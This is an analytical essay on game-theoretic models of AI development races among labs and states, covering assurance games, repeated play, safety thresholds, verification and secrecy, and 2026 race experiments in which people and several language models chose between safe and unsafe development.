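Some advocates of racing fear defeat as much as they fear losing control of AI. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this position with a state that sees a 10% chance of catastrophe if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the state doesn't. The state considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds superintelligence even though it knows that doing so endangers humanity.

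The 20% is the state's doubt about what its rival will do. If inspections reduced it to 5%, the same state would prefer to wait. The fear of losing has made the state much less tolerant of doubt, but this is still an assurance game, not a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose that q is 10%, D is 19, and two players who both build are equally likely to win. If the payoff from losing to a safe rival is −1, a player does best to hold back when the chance that its rival is building is below 53%. If that payoff is −19, as bad as a catastrophe, the limit falls to 10%. The payoff from losing doesn't affect whether a player would build alone, because a player whose rival has stopped cannot lose to it.

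However, this is true only if holding back means stopping. In RAND's model, a careful country keeps working and may still build AGI first, so its rival has reason to fear losing even when both are careful. Abraham and colleagues assume that B is positive, but their inequality depends only on the gap A − B. If the loser got −10 instead of 2, the value of accelerating in the example would rise from 2 to 5, and a cost of 3 would no longer prevent a dilemma. Agreements between labs to delay releases or test more carefully resemble RAND's careful pace more than a full stop. A lab that dreads its rival's success may therefore face a prisoner's dilemma under such an agreement but an assurance game under a verified halt.

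### Would the rival race anyway?

If a rival is certain to race, it makes little difference whether a mutual halt would have been an equilibrium. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do in that case, because they consider such certainty unrealistic. In 2025, they argued that no race to AGI was yet under way, since governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems and many leading models were still free to download. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung likewise write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

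Critics of a moratorium interpret the evidence differently. Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which pointed out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The announcement shows what one company intends, but may not show what the Chinese government would do if the United States offered to stop. But a government that fears defeat as much as catastrophe can tolerate only a small chance of being wrong, so even weak evidence of a race may lead it to join one.

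The belief can also be self-fulfilling. Arbel and Tokson describe a security dilemma, in which one state arms for defence, its rival sees a threat and arms too, and each takes the other's response as proof of hostility. In the five-lab assurance game, if rumours alone led every lab to think that each rival had a 40% chance of shipping, all of them would ship, and the rumours would seem to have been right.

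### Trust, verification and penalties

The remedy that works depends on which game the labs are playing. In the assurance game with five labs, each lab has reason to hold back once it learns that the others are holding back. No penalty is needed, because a lab that ships alone loses 0.5. In the original social dilemma, the same information doesn't change a lab's best choice. A lab has reason to stop shipping only if the payoffs change, for example through a penalty larger than the 2 it gains by shipping.

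Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly distinguish verification, which lets players see what the others are doing, from enforcement, which penalizes players who break an agreement. They want both, especially if racing turns out to be more tempting than they believe.

Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic, arguing that verification can be far from perfect when a race is much worse than cooperation. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, a mutual race 1, racing alone 2 and being left behind 0. (Their printed table swaps the last two numbers, which doesn't fit their description of the game.) A state then does best to cooperate if it thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to do the same. With the payoffs of the five-lab assurance game, a lab would need to be about 69% confident in each rival.

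They go too far when they add that two states could trust an agreement simply by showing each other that they are rational. In an assurance game, racing is also rational for a state that expects its rival to race. Each state needs to know how the other sees the risks and needs some reason to expect restraint, which inspections or a history of restraint can provide. Models in which players keep adjusting their speed also have two equilibria, so observing each other over time does not by itself determine which one the players reach.

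Labs that mistake a social dilemma for an assurance game may sign an agreement that each of them then breaks, while labs that make the opposite mistake may give up on an agreement that would have held. Grace argues that the word "race" encourages the second mistake, because people who believe their rivals are bound to go fast see no use in asking them to slow down. Penalties help in both games. In the assurance game, a penalty of 0.4 raises the number of shipping rivals that a lab can tolerate from one to two, and a penalty above 1.1 makes holding back the dominant strategy.

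The labs may also disagree about which game they are in. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards. If one thinks c is 1 and the other thinks it is 3, the first accelerates whatever the other does, and the second accelerates in response although it would have preferred restraint. Restraint is slightly more robust with five labs. In the assurance game, four of them can still hold back if the fifth always ships, since each gets −1.4 by holding back and −1.5 by shipping. But holding back is then the better choice for each of the four only if each of the other three has less than about an 8% chance of shipping, and if a second lab is sure to ship, the rest do better by shipping too.

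## How repetition, leads and secrecy decide between racing and pacing

In the five-lab example, the labs have so far decided only once. Real labs release one model after another and can react to what their rivals did last time. Expecting that reaction can make restraint worthwhile for a lab, even when shipping is the dominant strategy in each round.

### Repeating the five-lab game

Suppose the five labs play the original social dilemma repeatedly, with no known last round. Each lab values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now, where δ, the *discount factor*, is between 0 and 1. Each lab follows a *grim trigger*: it holds back until any lab ships, then ships in every later round.

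If all five labs hold back, each gets 0 in every round. A lab that ships first gets 2 in that round, while the others still hold back, and −2 in every later round, when they ship too. The later losses are worth 2δ/(1 − δ). When δ is 0.5 or more, these losses are at least 2, so no lab gains by shipping first. The others' threat to ship in response is credible because each lab does best to ship when all its rivals are shipping.

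Secrecy weakens the threat of retaliation because a lab that ships earns 2 in each round until the other labs discover the breach and react. If that takes k rounds, restraint is sustainable only if δᵏ is at least 0.5.

| Rounds before rivals react | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lowest δ that sustains restraint** | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

A lab also has less to fear from retaliation if the competition may soon end, for example because one lab wins it for good. Suppose δ is 0.9 and there is a 10% chance after each round that the game ends and all payoffs stop. The labs then value the next round at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the present one. If detection takes four rounds, the risk of an early end raises a lab's total payoff from breaking ranks from −6.2 to 1.5. Holding back yields 0, so the lab does better by breaking ranks. If rivals reacted after a single round, 0.81 would still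 be high enough to sustain restraint.

In any one round, shipping still gives a lab 2 more than holding back, whatever the others do in that round. But a strategy in the repeated game is a plan for all rounds, and rivals' later choices can depend on what the lab does now. With δ = 0.9, a lab that always ships against four grim-trigger rivals who react after one round gets 2 − 18 = −16, whereas it would get 0 by holding back. Against four rivals that always ship, always shipping gets −20 and is the best response, since always holding back gets −40. No plan is best against every rival, so shipping is no longer dominant. Universal restraint and universal shipping are both equilibria, much as in the assurance game.

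This depends on the labs not knowing when the game will end. If they knew which round was the last, they would all ship in it. Nobody could then threaten to retaliate for shipping in the round before, so they would all ship in that round too, and so on back to the first.

A grim trigger is also dangerous, because a single false alarm ends restraint forever. Milder threats can work. With δ = 0.9 and a reaction after one round, two rounds of universal shipping reduce the offender's payoff by 1.8 + 1.62 = 3.42, which is more than the 2 it gained, and the labs can then return to restraint. If the breach stays hidden for four rounds, the retaliation has to last eight.

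### A race against a moving safety threshold

Every round of this example is the same, but a real lab that races builds up a lead and may build up danger too. Fudenberg and Koh include both in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. At every moment, each of two firms chooses a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold represents the capability that safety research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1.

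A disaster that ends both firms' profits can strike at any moment, but only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. The rate at which disasters arrive, called the *hazard*, depends on how far that firm is above the threshold and never falls as the distance grows. Pausing above the threshold does not end the danger at once, because safety has to catch up first.

Before a disaster, a firm with capability A₁ whose rival has capability A₂ earns profits at the rate exp(αA₁ − βA₂). The firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r.

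Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of play. In the racing profile, both firms always develop at full speed. In the pacing profile, tied firms at the threshold advance at speed g, so they never enter the danger zone. Tied firms a little above the threshold pause until safety catches up, but those far above it race, because they would lose too much by waiting. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader chooses when to slow down for it.

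The hazard can change during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh reduce it to a single number, the *effective hazard*. This is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same as under the changing hazard. Two cutoffs then divide the possible cases.

| Effective hazard | Which profiles are equilibria |
|---|---|
| **Below (1 − g)(α − β)** | Racing only |
| **Between the cutoffs** | Racing and pacing |
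| **Above (1 − g)α** | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff is the extra growth in profits that each firm gets if both race instead of pacing. The upper cutoff is the extra growth that one firm gets by racing, given what its rival does, and it is larger because a firm that speeds up alone ignores the profits it takes from its rival. Between the two cutoffs, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither gains by slowing down while the other keeps racing.

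In one of their numerical cases, α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. If two firms are tied at the threshold, each gets 0.400 per unit of its initial rate of profit from pacing forever and 0.345 from racing forever. The hazard here rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold. If both firms race, the chance that a disaster has already happened passes 50% at time 0.66, when they are only 0.33 above the threshold.

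The middle region is where the firms can be trapped into racing. This trap fits the weak claim, since each firm would pace if its rival did. When the hazard is below the lower cutoff, permanent pacing is not an equilibrium, and it would also give both firms lower profits than racing. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the firms also discount the future heavily enough, no other path gives them a higher combined profit than racing. A low hazard therefore makes racing inevitable, but not a dilemma for the firms.

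### What the leader and the follower do

Suppose that one firm in the numerical case is at the threshold and its rival is 0.1 behind. If the leader slows to speed g and the follower races, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. Racing from the start is worth 0.345 to the leader. Slowing down is worth 0.370 if both firms pace once they are level, but only 0.340 if the follower keeps racing and the leader has to start racing again. The leader therefore gives up its lead only if it expects the follower to stop racing once it has caught up.

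A larger lead makes waiting less attractive, because the benefits of pacing together come later. With these numbers, a leader that is ahead by more than about 0.29 does better to race forever than to slow down at once, even if it can count on the follower to pace later. The leader also keeps racing when its capability is already far above the safety threshold.

The follower races under both profiles. In the pacing profile it has good reason to, because catching up slowly would keep the leader waiting and make the leader less willing to slow down. A follower's rapid progress is therefore weak evidence about its intentions. An outsider could tell whether the follower would pace or keep racing only after it had caught up.

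Above the upper cutoff, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium, because the danger is so great that a leader would gain by pacing for a while even against a rival that never stops racing.

### What faster safety progress changes

Faster progress in safety makes racing less dangerous, because the firms pull away from the threshold more slowly. It also reduces what a firm gives up by pacing, because a pacing firm can move faster. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the second effect is at least as strong as the first, so faster safety progress never favours racing.

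In the simplest case, the hazard jumps to 0.9 once capability exceeds the threshold and stays there. With α = 2 and β = 1, the equilibria depend on the speed of safety as follows.

| Safety speed g | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.05** | 0.95 | 1.9 | Racing only |
| **0.5** | 0.5 | 1 | Racing and pacing |
| **0.6** | 0.4 | 0.8 | Pacing only |

However, if the hazard starts from zero at the threshold and rises gradually, fast safety progress may never remove the racing equilibrium. As g approaches 1, racing firms gain little over pacing ones, but they also move past the threshold very slowly, and these effects offset each other. With α = 2, β = 1 and r = 3, racing remains an equilibrium at every safety speed below 1 if the hazard rises by no more than 4 per unit of distance. The firms would then still need a reason to expect each other to pace.

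The firms can also support pacing with a grim trigger like the one in the five-lab game. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat works exactly when pacing together is worth at least as much to each firm as racing together.

Cooperation between firms can still be unsafe. Fudenberg and Koh find that when profits grow fast enough compared with the discount rate and the hazard, there is an equilibrium in which the firms take turns developing beyond the safety threshold. Both earn more than they would by pacing, but they accept a risk of disaster that pacing would avoid. An agreement that raises both labs' profits could therefore increase the danger to everyone else.

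### Capabilities hidden until deployment

A lab's rivals can try its released models, but they may know little about the ones it hasn't released yet. In an extension of their model, Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm deploys its systems after a fixed lag and that its rival cannot observe them before then. They also assume that only deployed systems produce profits and danger.

If a firm secretly switches from pacing to racing, its rival keeps pacing until the lag has passed. By then the firm has a lead that its rival never closes, because the rival can race no faster than the firm does. The table gives the value of racing in secret, with a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold and the other values as in the numerical case. Pacing is worth 0.400 whatever the lag.

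| Deployment lag | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Value of racing in secret** | 0.345 | 0.377 | 0.395 | 0.410 |

At a hazard of 0.9, pacing can last as long as the lag is no more than about 0.61. If the hazard were 0.6, the firms would have less to fear from a race, and the limit would drop to about 0.09. Pacing can last at any lag if the hazard is 1 or more, but it cannot last at all if the hazard is below 0.5.

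Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. They suggest placing an evaluator inside the company, such as METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models. A lab that delays releasing a finished model for safety reasons also lengthens the time its rivals can't see what it has. Unless the lab discloses its progress in some other way, the delay could make an agreement about development harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh's model does not quite cover this case, because its firms cannot choose the lag.

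### How fast news of a stop must travel

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* examines the opposite kind of signal, in a model where it matters whether a firm can see that its rival has stopped. Each firm develops at full speed until it stops, and it can't start again. The danger comes only from advancing the frontier, so it ends as soon as both have stopped.

If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes past the point where a firm would want to stop even if its rival had already stopped. Either firm can stop there, knowing that the other will see this and prefer to stop too. The argument extends to more than two firms.

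When news of a stop is delayed, the firm that stops falls behind and remains exposed to the danger until its rival finds out. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a hazard of 1, a discount rate of 0.1, and profits that grow at a rate of 0.5 with a firm's own progress and shrink at a rate of 0.25 with its rival's. Per unit of current profit, a firm gets 10 if both stop now, 1.18 if both race forever, and 0.74 if it stops and its rival never notices.

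Racing forever is an equilibrium here only if news of a stop takes more than 15 units of time to arrive on average. That is much longer than the race itself, which at this hazard lasts one unit on average before disaster. A joint stop is worth so much more than a race that even a small chance of the news arriving in time justifies stopping first. The threshold would be lower if the firms valued the future less or gained more from progress. Even when the delay exceeds the threshold, racing forever is only the worst of several equilibria.

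Faster news creates a different temptation, to let the other firm stop first. The firm that stops second gains a small lead, so each may hold out for a while. The faster the news travels, the smaller that lead is and the sooner both firms stop.

The problem is harder when a firm doubts that its rival would ever stop. Suppose, in the same example, that each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational and would stop under the right conditions. The average delay then has the following effect.

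| Average delay before news of a stop arrives | What happens |
|---|---|
| **Longer than about 2.3** | Stopping together at once and racing forever are both equilibria |
| **Between about 0.56 and 2.3** | The firms race until disaster |
| **Shorter than about 0.56** | Racing forever is no longer an equilibrium |

Better monitoring therefore does harm at first and helps only once it is very fast. When firms are slow to learn whether a rival has stopped, one that waits for proof may be caught in a disaster first, so two rational firms may prefer to stop at an agreed date without proof. When they learn somewhat faster, waiting for proof becomes safe enough to be tempting, and if both firms wait, neither stops. When they learn very quickly, a firm can stop first without losing much, because a rational rival will soon follow.

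This problem shrinks as trust grows, but when trust is too low, even instant news is not enough. In the example, a developer never benefits from stopping first without proof if the chance that its rival is rational is below about 5%.

### Knowing where rivals stand

Labs may also learn about their rivals' capabilities, as distinct from their actions. In the race Armstrong and colleagues studied, knowledge of everyone's capability could make disaster more likely. Emery-Xu and colleagues show how much this result depends on assuming that the best performer always wins.

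Their model of two states keeps the trade-off between precaution and performance but adds luck. A state that leads by d in performance wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−md)), where m measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 99% if m is 50. The race of Armstrong and colleagues is the limit of infinite m, where the smallest lead guarantees victory.

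As in that race, the states take the fewest risks when they know nobody's capability, not even their own. Whether it is safer for each to know only its own capability or for both to know both capabilities depends on m. In the main numerical case, with fairly high enmity, knowing both is more dangerous than knowing only one's own only when m is above about 6.

When two states learn each other's capabilities and find they are far apart, they compete less, because cutting precautions would hardly change who wins. If they find they are close and a small lead is decisive, they cut precautions sharply. When luck matters more, close rivals gain less from each cut and quickly become more careful. Under secrecy, a weak state doesn't know whether its rival is strong or weak, so it keeps taking risks.

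Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both dangers with the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built up its own force rapidly. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. In the space race, by contrast, the Soviet lead was small and public, and the United States launched a satellite within four months of Sputnik. The cases show that both mechanisms are plausible, but they don't test the model, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it.

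Precautions also fall when the loser's technology can cause a disaster. In the earlier two-team race with µ = 1, e = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, each team's precaution falls from 0.5 to 0.25 if both teams' precautions count equally, because each team then gets only half the benefit of its own care. Labs that all have products on the market are closer to the case where both teams' precautions count.

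### When a laggard cuts corners

It is not obvious whether a close race or an uneven one is more dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) compares them in a model where two states learn about a technology over time. At each step, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker but safer one, or wait until it knows more.

A state that is far behind waits, because it has little chance of winning even if it takes risks. A laggard that would not much mind losing also waits. A capable laggard facing a bitter enemy gambles, because that is its best chance of winning and because the risk of disaster falls if it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this laggard to a runner who is just far enough behind to win only by cutting corners.

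In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, restraint also becomes easier when the laggard catches up, because the leader then gives up nothing by slowing down. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, the reason is that the laggard no longer needs to gamble.

They also find that safer technology can make the race more dangerous. In an example with low enmity, the laggard waits if deploying the most powerful version carries a roughly 17% to 20% risk of disaster. Above 20%, the leader also waits. If safety research lowers that risk from just above 17% to just below it, both states always deploy the most powerful version they have, and the overall chance of disaster rises. Further safety improvements lower it again. These figures describe the safest equilibrium in each case, so actual rivals might do worse.

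This result only seems to conflict with Fudenberg and Koh's finding that faster safety progress favours pacing, because the two papers study different kinds of progress. In Stafford and colleagues' model, progress makes a given deployment less likely to go wrong. The equivalent in Fudenberg and Koh's model is a lower hazard at every distance from the threshold, which also favours racing. A threshold that rises faster favours pacing, because firms can then advance at a higher speed without any risk.

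A leader may be able to persuade a laggard to stay out of the most dangerous part of a race by sharing other discoveries with it. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, compare this to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power. Regular payments would not work as well, because the leader could stop paying once it was too far ahead for the laggard to return to the race. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to return, which gives the leader a reason to honour the bargain.

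Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards for coming first are high, such a bargain is possible only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. They also find that the bargain can survive when neither side can fully check what the other is doing.

### Seeing a rival's position and seeing a breach

The risk that Emery-Xu and colleagues find in public information is compatible with Fudenberg and Koh's case for transparency. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, each state chooses its precautions once and cannot respond afterwards. A state that learns its rival is close therefore learns only how much it could gain by being less careful. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the firms keep adjusting, so each can respond when it sees the other speed up. Because each firm expects this response, it has much less to gain from speeding up.

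In the five-lab game, a lab that learns its four rivals have finished models as good as its own still gets a payoff 2 higher in that round by shipping than by holding back. But discovering breaches sooner makes restraint easier to sustain, because the discount factor the labs need falls from 0.84 to 0.5 when they can discover a breach after one round instead of four.

The best arrangement for labs in a close race might therefore be an inspector who reports whether each lab has kept to an agreed speed, without revealing how capable its systems are. This would be enough for two labs that start level and pace together, but a leader that has slowed down to let a rival catch up also needs to know how far behind the rival is and whether the rival stops racing when it draws level.

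## What people and language models do in race experiments

Researchers use models of AI races to work out what players with given payoffs should do. In two studies from 2026, people and language models played such a race for payoffs that the experimenters had set. The results can show whether players stick to the faster, riskier option whatever a rival does or adjust to the rival's moves, but not what real labs stand to gain from shipping.

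### A race between two companies

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people through the online platform Prolific and paired them at random. Each participant ran an imaginary company and chose in every round between Safe development, which moved the company 1 step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so races lasted nine rounds on average. Participants could see both companies' last moves, earnings, progress and risk.

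The round payoffs were those given earlier for a two-company race. A Safe choice earned 1 unit against a Safe rival and 0.6 against an Unsafe one, while an Unsafe choice earned 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one. The company in front at the end also won 100 units, or each company won 50 if they tied.

A company that won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of the company's choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner that had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds faced a 20% risk. A company that finished behind faced no risk and kept its earnings from the rounds.

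Of 471 recruits, 340 completed the experiment. The main regressions use 2,888 choices by 338 participants, from the second round onwards.

### What the experiment did not find

In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, participants chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60% (56.4% and 55.8% of the time, from the second round on). Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han had registered the prediction that people would choose Safe more often at 90%.

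The second registered hypothesis was that a person's attitude to risk would predict their choices in the race. Each participant first picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain payment to a large but uncertain one. Their choice of gamble did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after their first results differed from what their model had predicted. This group chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time. The difference from the other groups is statistically significant in a simple comparison but not in the regressions. The groups also differed in makeup, with South Africans accounting for about 69% of participants in the 10% group, 23% in the 60% group and 43% in the 90% group.

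### How participants responded to their rivals

Fernández Domingos and Han chose the remaining analyses after seeing these null results, so the other findings are exploratory. The strongest predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival choosing Unsafe in the previous round. In the simplest regression that includes this predictor, its coefficient is 0.863, which multiplies the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 2.4. A participant with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after the rival chose Safe would have about a 70% chance after the rival chose Unsafe.

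In the fullest regression, the coefficient is 0.607 (p = 0.002) for participants whose own last choice was Safe. It falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057) in the preregistered model, which gives each pair its own baseline level of Unsafe play. Part of the larger coefficient may reflect lasting differences between pairs rather than a response to the last move.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both companies had just chosen Safe, each step a participant trailed by raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third (coefficient −0.296 for being ahead, p = 0.048). Without the first-round choice in the regression, this effect is not significant (−0.238, p = 0.113). The effect also reverses for participants who had just chosen Unsafe. If their rival had chosen Safe, the coefficient becomes −0.296 + 0.466 = 0.17, so participants who were ahead were slightly more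 likely to choose Unsafe again.

People whose first choice was Unsafe tended to choose Unsafe more often later. The coefficient is 0.291 (p < 0.05), and it falls to 0.217 (p < 0.1) when the regression controls for the previous round's moves and the gap between the companies. This tendency could reflect a lasting habit or an early view of how to win.

Together, these factors leave most of the variation unexplained. *Humans Are More Diverse* used five facts about the race to predict people's next choices and reached a balanced accuracy of 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

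### Dominant in a round but not over the race

With these payoffs, Unsafe is strictly dominant within a round. To see whether it is also dominant over the whole race, Fernández Domingos and Han consider players who pick Safe or Unsafe at the start and never change.

Over nine rounds, two Safe companies earn 9 + 50 = 59 each, including 50 from the prize. Without a setback, two Unsafe companies would get 18 + 50 = 68 each, and an Unsafe company facing a Safe one would get 21.6 + 100 = 121.6, while its rival gets 5.4. An Unsafe company that wins or ties keeps its total with probability 1 − p, where p is the maximum risk. The table gives a company's expected payoff.

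| Maximum risk | Safe against Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| **60%** | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| **90%** | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

Both companies choosing Safe is an equilibrium if 59 is at least 121.6(1 − p), which is true when the maximum risk, p, is about 0.515 or more. Both choosing Unsafe is an equilibrium if 68(1 − p) is at least 5.4, which is true when p is about 0.921 or less. Only mutual Unsafe is an equilibrium below 0.515, both outcomes are equilibria between the two thresholds, and only mutual Safe is an equilibrium above 0.921.

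A player who chooses Unsafe nine times against a Safe rival gains 12.6 from the rounds and another 50 from the prize, but also takes on a 60% chance of losing the whole 121.6. No single round's payoff includes that risk. The better plan is therefore the same as the rival's, whether Safe or Unsafe, as in an assurance game.

When the maximum risk is below about 13%, two Unsafe companies do better than two Safe ones, so racing was the better joint choice for the 10% group. Above that level two Safe companies do better, so Fernández Domingos and Han call the race a social dilemma at 60% and 90%. But neither of those groups faced a strict dilemma, in which the unsafe plan is also dominant, because that happens only between 13% and 51%. The experiment didn't test that range, so it provides little evidence of how people behave there.

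Mutual safety is harder to sustain if players can change their choice between rounds. Against a rival that always chooses Safe, a company that chooses Unsafe once in nine rounds finishes half a step ahead and wins the entire prize. If the maximum risk is 60%, the company's risk is only 6.7%, and its expected payoff is about 103, instead of the 59 it would get by always choosing Safe. Even if the maximum is 90%, its expected payoff is about 99. For both companies to keep choosing Safe, some response has to make a single Unsafe choice unprofitable.

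### An evolutionary model of the choices

Fernández Domingos and Han include such responses in a model with four strategies. One always chooses Safe and another always chooses Unsafe. The other two copy the rival's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. Players in a simulated population tend to imitate strategies that earn more and occasionally switch at random.

When the maximum risk is 10% or 60%, players in equilibrium either choose Unsafe every round or start with Unsafe and then copy the other player. Either way, both players choose Unsafe throughout. At 90%, the only equilibrium strategy is to start with Safe and then copy, so two players who use it stay Safe for the whole race. Against a player who always chooses Unsafe, the copier finishes half a step behind, which protects it from the setback. It earns 0.6 + 16 = 16.6 over nine rounds, while choosing Unsafe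 throughout would earn it 6.8.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, the model predicts Unsafe play of 99.2%, 98.0% and 1.9% at the three risk levels if players strongly favour successful strategies. The rates for people were 64%, 56% and 56%.

To fit the human choices, Fernández Domingos and Han raise the rate of random switching to 5% and make imitation much less sensitive to payoffs. With the best fit, a player who sees a strategy earning 50 units more than their own adopts it only 62% of the time. The model then reproduces the general pattern, with more Unsafe play in the 10% group and little difference between the other two. This is only modest support for the four strategies, because half of all choices would be Unsafe if players used all four equally often. A model with this much randomness therefore starts close to the human figures whatever the payoffs are.

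### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse*, published in August 2026, tested seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the two-company race. Five of them were small or fast versions, not their makers' strongest models. The table shows how often each model chose Unsafe in the first five rounds, averaged over the three risk levels.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
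| **GPT-5-nano** | 17% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 22% |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 33% |
| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 54% |
| **People** | 56% |
| **Gemini-3-Flash** | 73% |
| **Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite** | between 73% and 83% |
| **Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite** | 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but people varied far more than most of the models. The researchers sorted the first five rounds of play into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three.

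The models also responded differently to risk. As the maximum risk rose from 10% to 90%, Gemini-3-Flash went from choosing Unsafe every time to choosing it 54% of the time, while GPT-5-nano stayed between 12% and 15%. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost always at 10% and almost never at 90%, and its average of 33% implies that it mostly chose Safe at 60% too. At each risk level, this pattern gives both players the highest payoff if neither ever changes its choice, but that does not show that the model calculated those payoffs.

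Instructions also had a large effect. The researchers told some models how their company's executive felt about risk, on a six-level scale from cautious to fond of risk. Going from the lowest level to the highest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano responded far more to this than to changes in the maximum risk, while Claude Opus 5 responded even more strongly to the maximum risk. If companies let AI agents make such decisions, a line in the instructions could sometimes affect their choices more than the payoffs do.

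It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. The researchers tested comprehension in detail only for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the group of seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17%. In another test, replacing the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q affected its play, as did swapping the letters. The human participants had to pass a comprehension test before taking part.

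### More than two companies

*Humans Are More Diverse* also ran races with three, four and five companies. In each round, the companies share a benefit of 4 in proportion to their speed, and each company that chooses Safe loses 1. The prize of 100 still goes to the company in front.

Extra rivals should make restraint harder in this game. If five companies all choose Safe throughout, each gets a fifth of the prize, while a single company choosing Unsafe would win all of it. If companies never change their choice, the more of them there are, the higher the maximum risk must be for universal safety to be an equilibrium.

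| Companies | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lowest maximum risk** | 51% | 69% | 78% | 83% |

With three or more companies, all playing Unsafe is also an equilibrium at any maximum risk, because a company that alone stays Safe earns nothing or loses money. At a maximum risk of 60%, the race is an assurance game for two companies but a social dilemma in the strict sense for five. With five, Unsafe is the better plan for each company whatever the other four do, yet each expects to earn about 11 if all choose Unsafe and 18 if all choose Safe.

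These larger races included only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, which made 6,120 decisions over 180 races. With three, four and five companies, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, while GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of companies. GPT-5.4-nano's rates were well above its 54% in the two-company race, but the prompts and payoffs also differed, and there was no matched two-company race for comparison.

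GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, choosing Unsafe 33% of the time in last place and 20% in first. When the researchers described its executive as fond of risk, it chose Unsafe less often in last place (50%) than in first (63%). This reversal may arise partly because a company that often chooses Unsafe moves faster and so tends to be in front. The same problem affects the human results on race position.

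### From participants to companies

The stakes for people were tiny. A hundred units were worth £2, so at a maximum risk of 60% a participant facing a Safe rival expected £1.18 from always choosing Safe and 97p from always choosing Unsafe. Someone who always chose Unsafe because the faster race was more fun gave up an expected 21p. Executives with billions of dollars and their own jobs at stake may be more careful, or they may find the prize harder to resist.

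Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the Unsafe play came from competition. Some people might have chosen the faster, better-paid option even if they were developing the technology alone. The choice combined speed of development with safety, so participants didn't decide whether to release a finished product.

In the experiment, a setback wiped out only that company's earnings, whereas a serious AI accident could hurt every lab. If a setback to either company wiped out both companies' earnings, the best responses would stay the same for players who never change their choice, because each company already bears the full risk of its own setback and cannot control its rival's. But at a maximum risk of 10%, two Unsafe companies would each expect 55 instead of 61, which is less than the 59 they would get from mutual safety. Shared risk would turn the one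 treatment in which racing suited both players into a social dilemma. Concern for the other player might make people more careful, but the experiment did not test this.

Copying a rival's last move also works best when there are only two players. A participant who answers an Unsafe move with another then hurts only the company that made the first one. Among five labs, the same response would also hurt the three that had held back, and they might retaliate.

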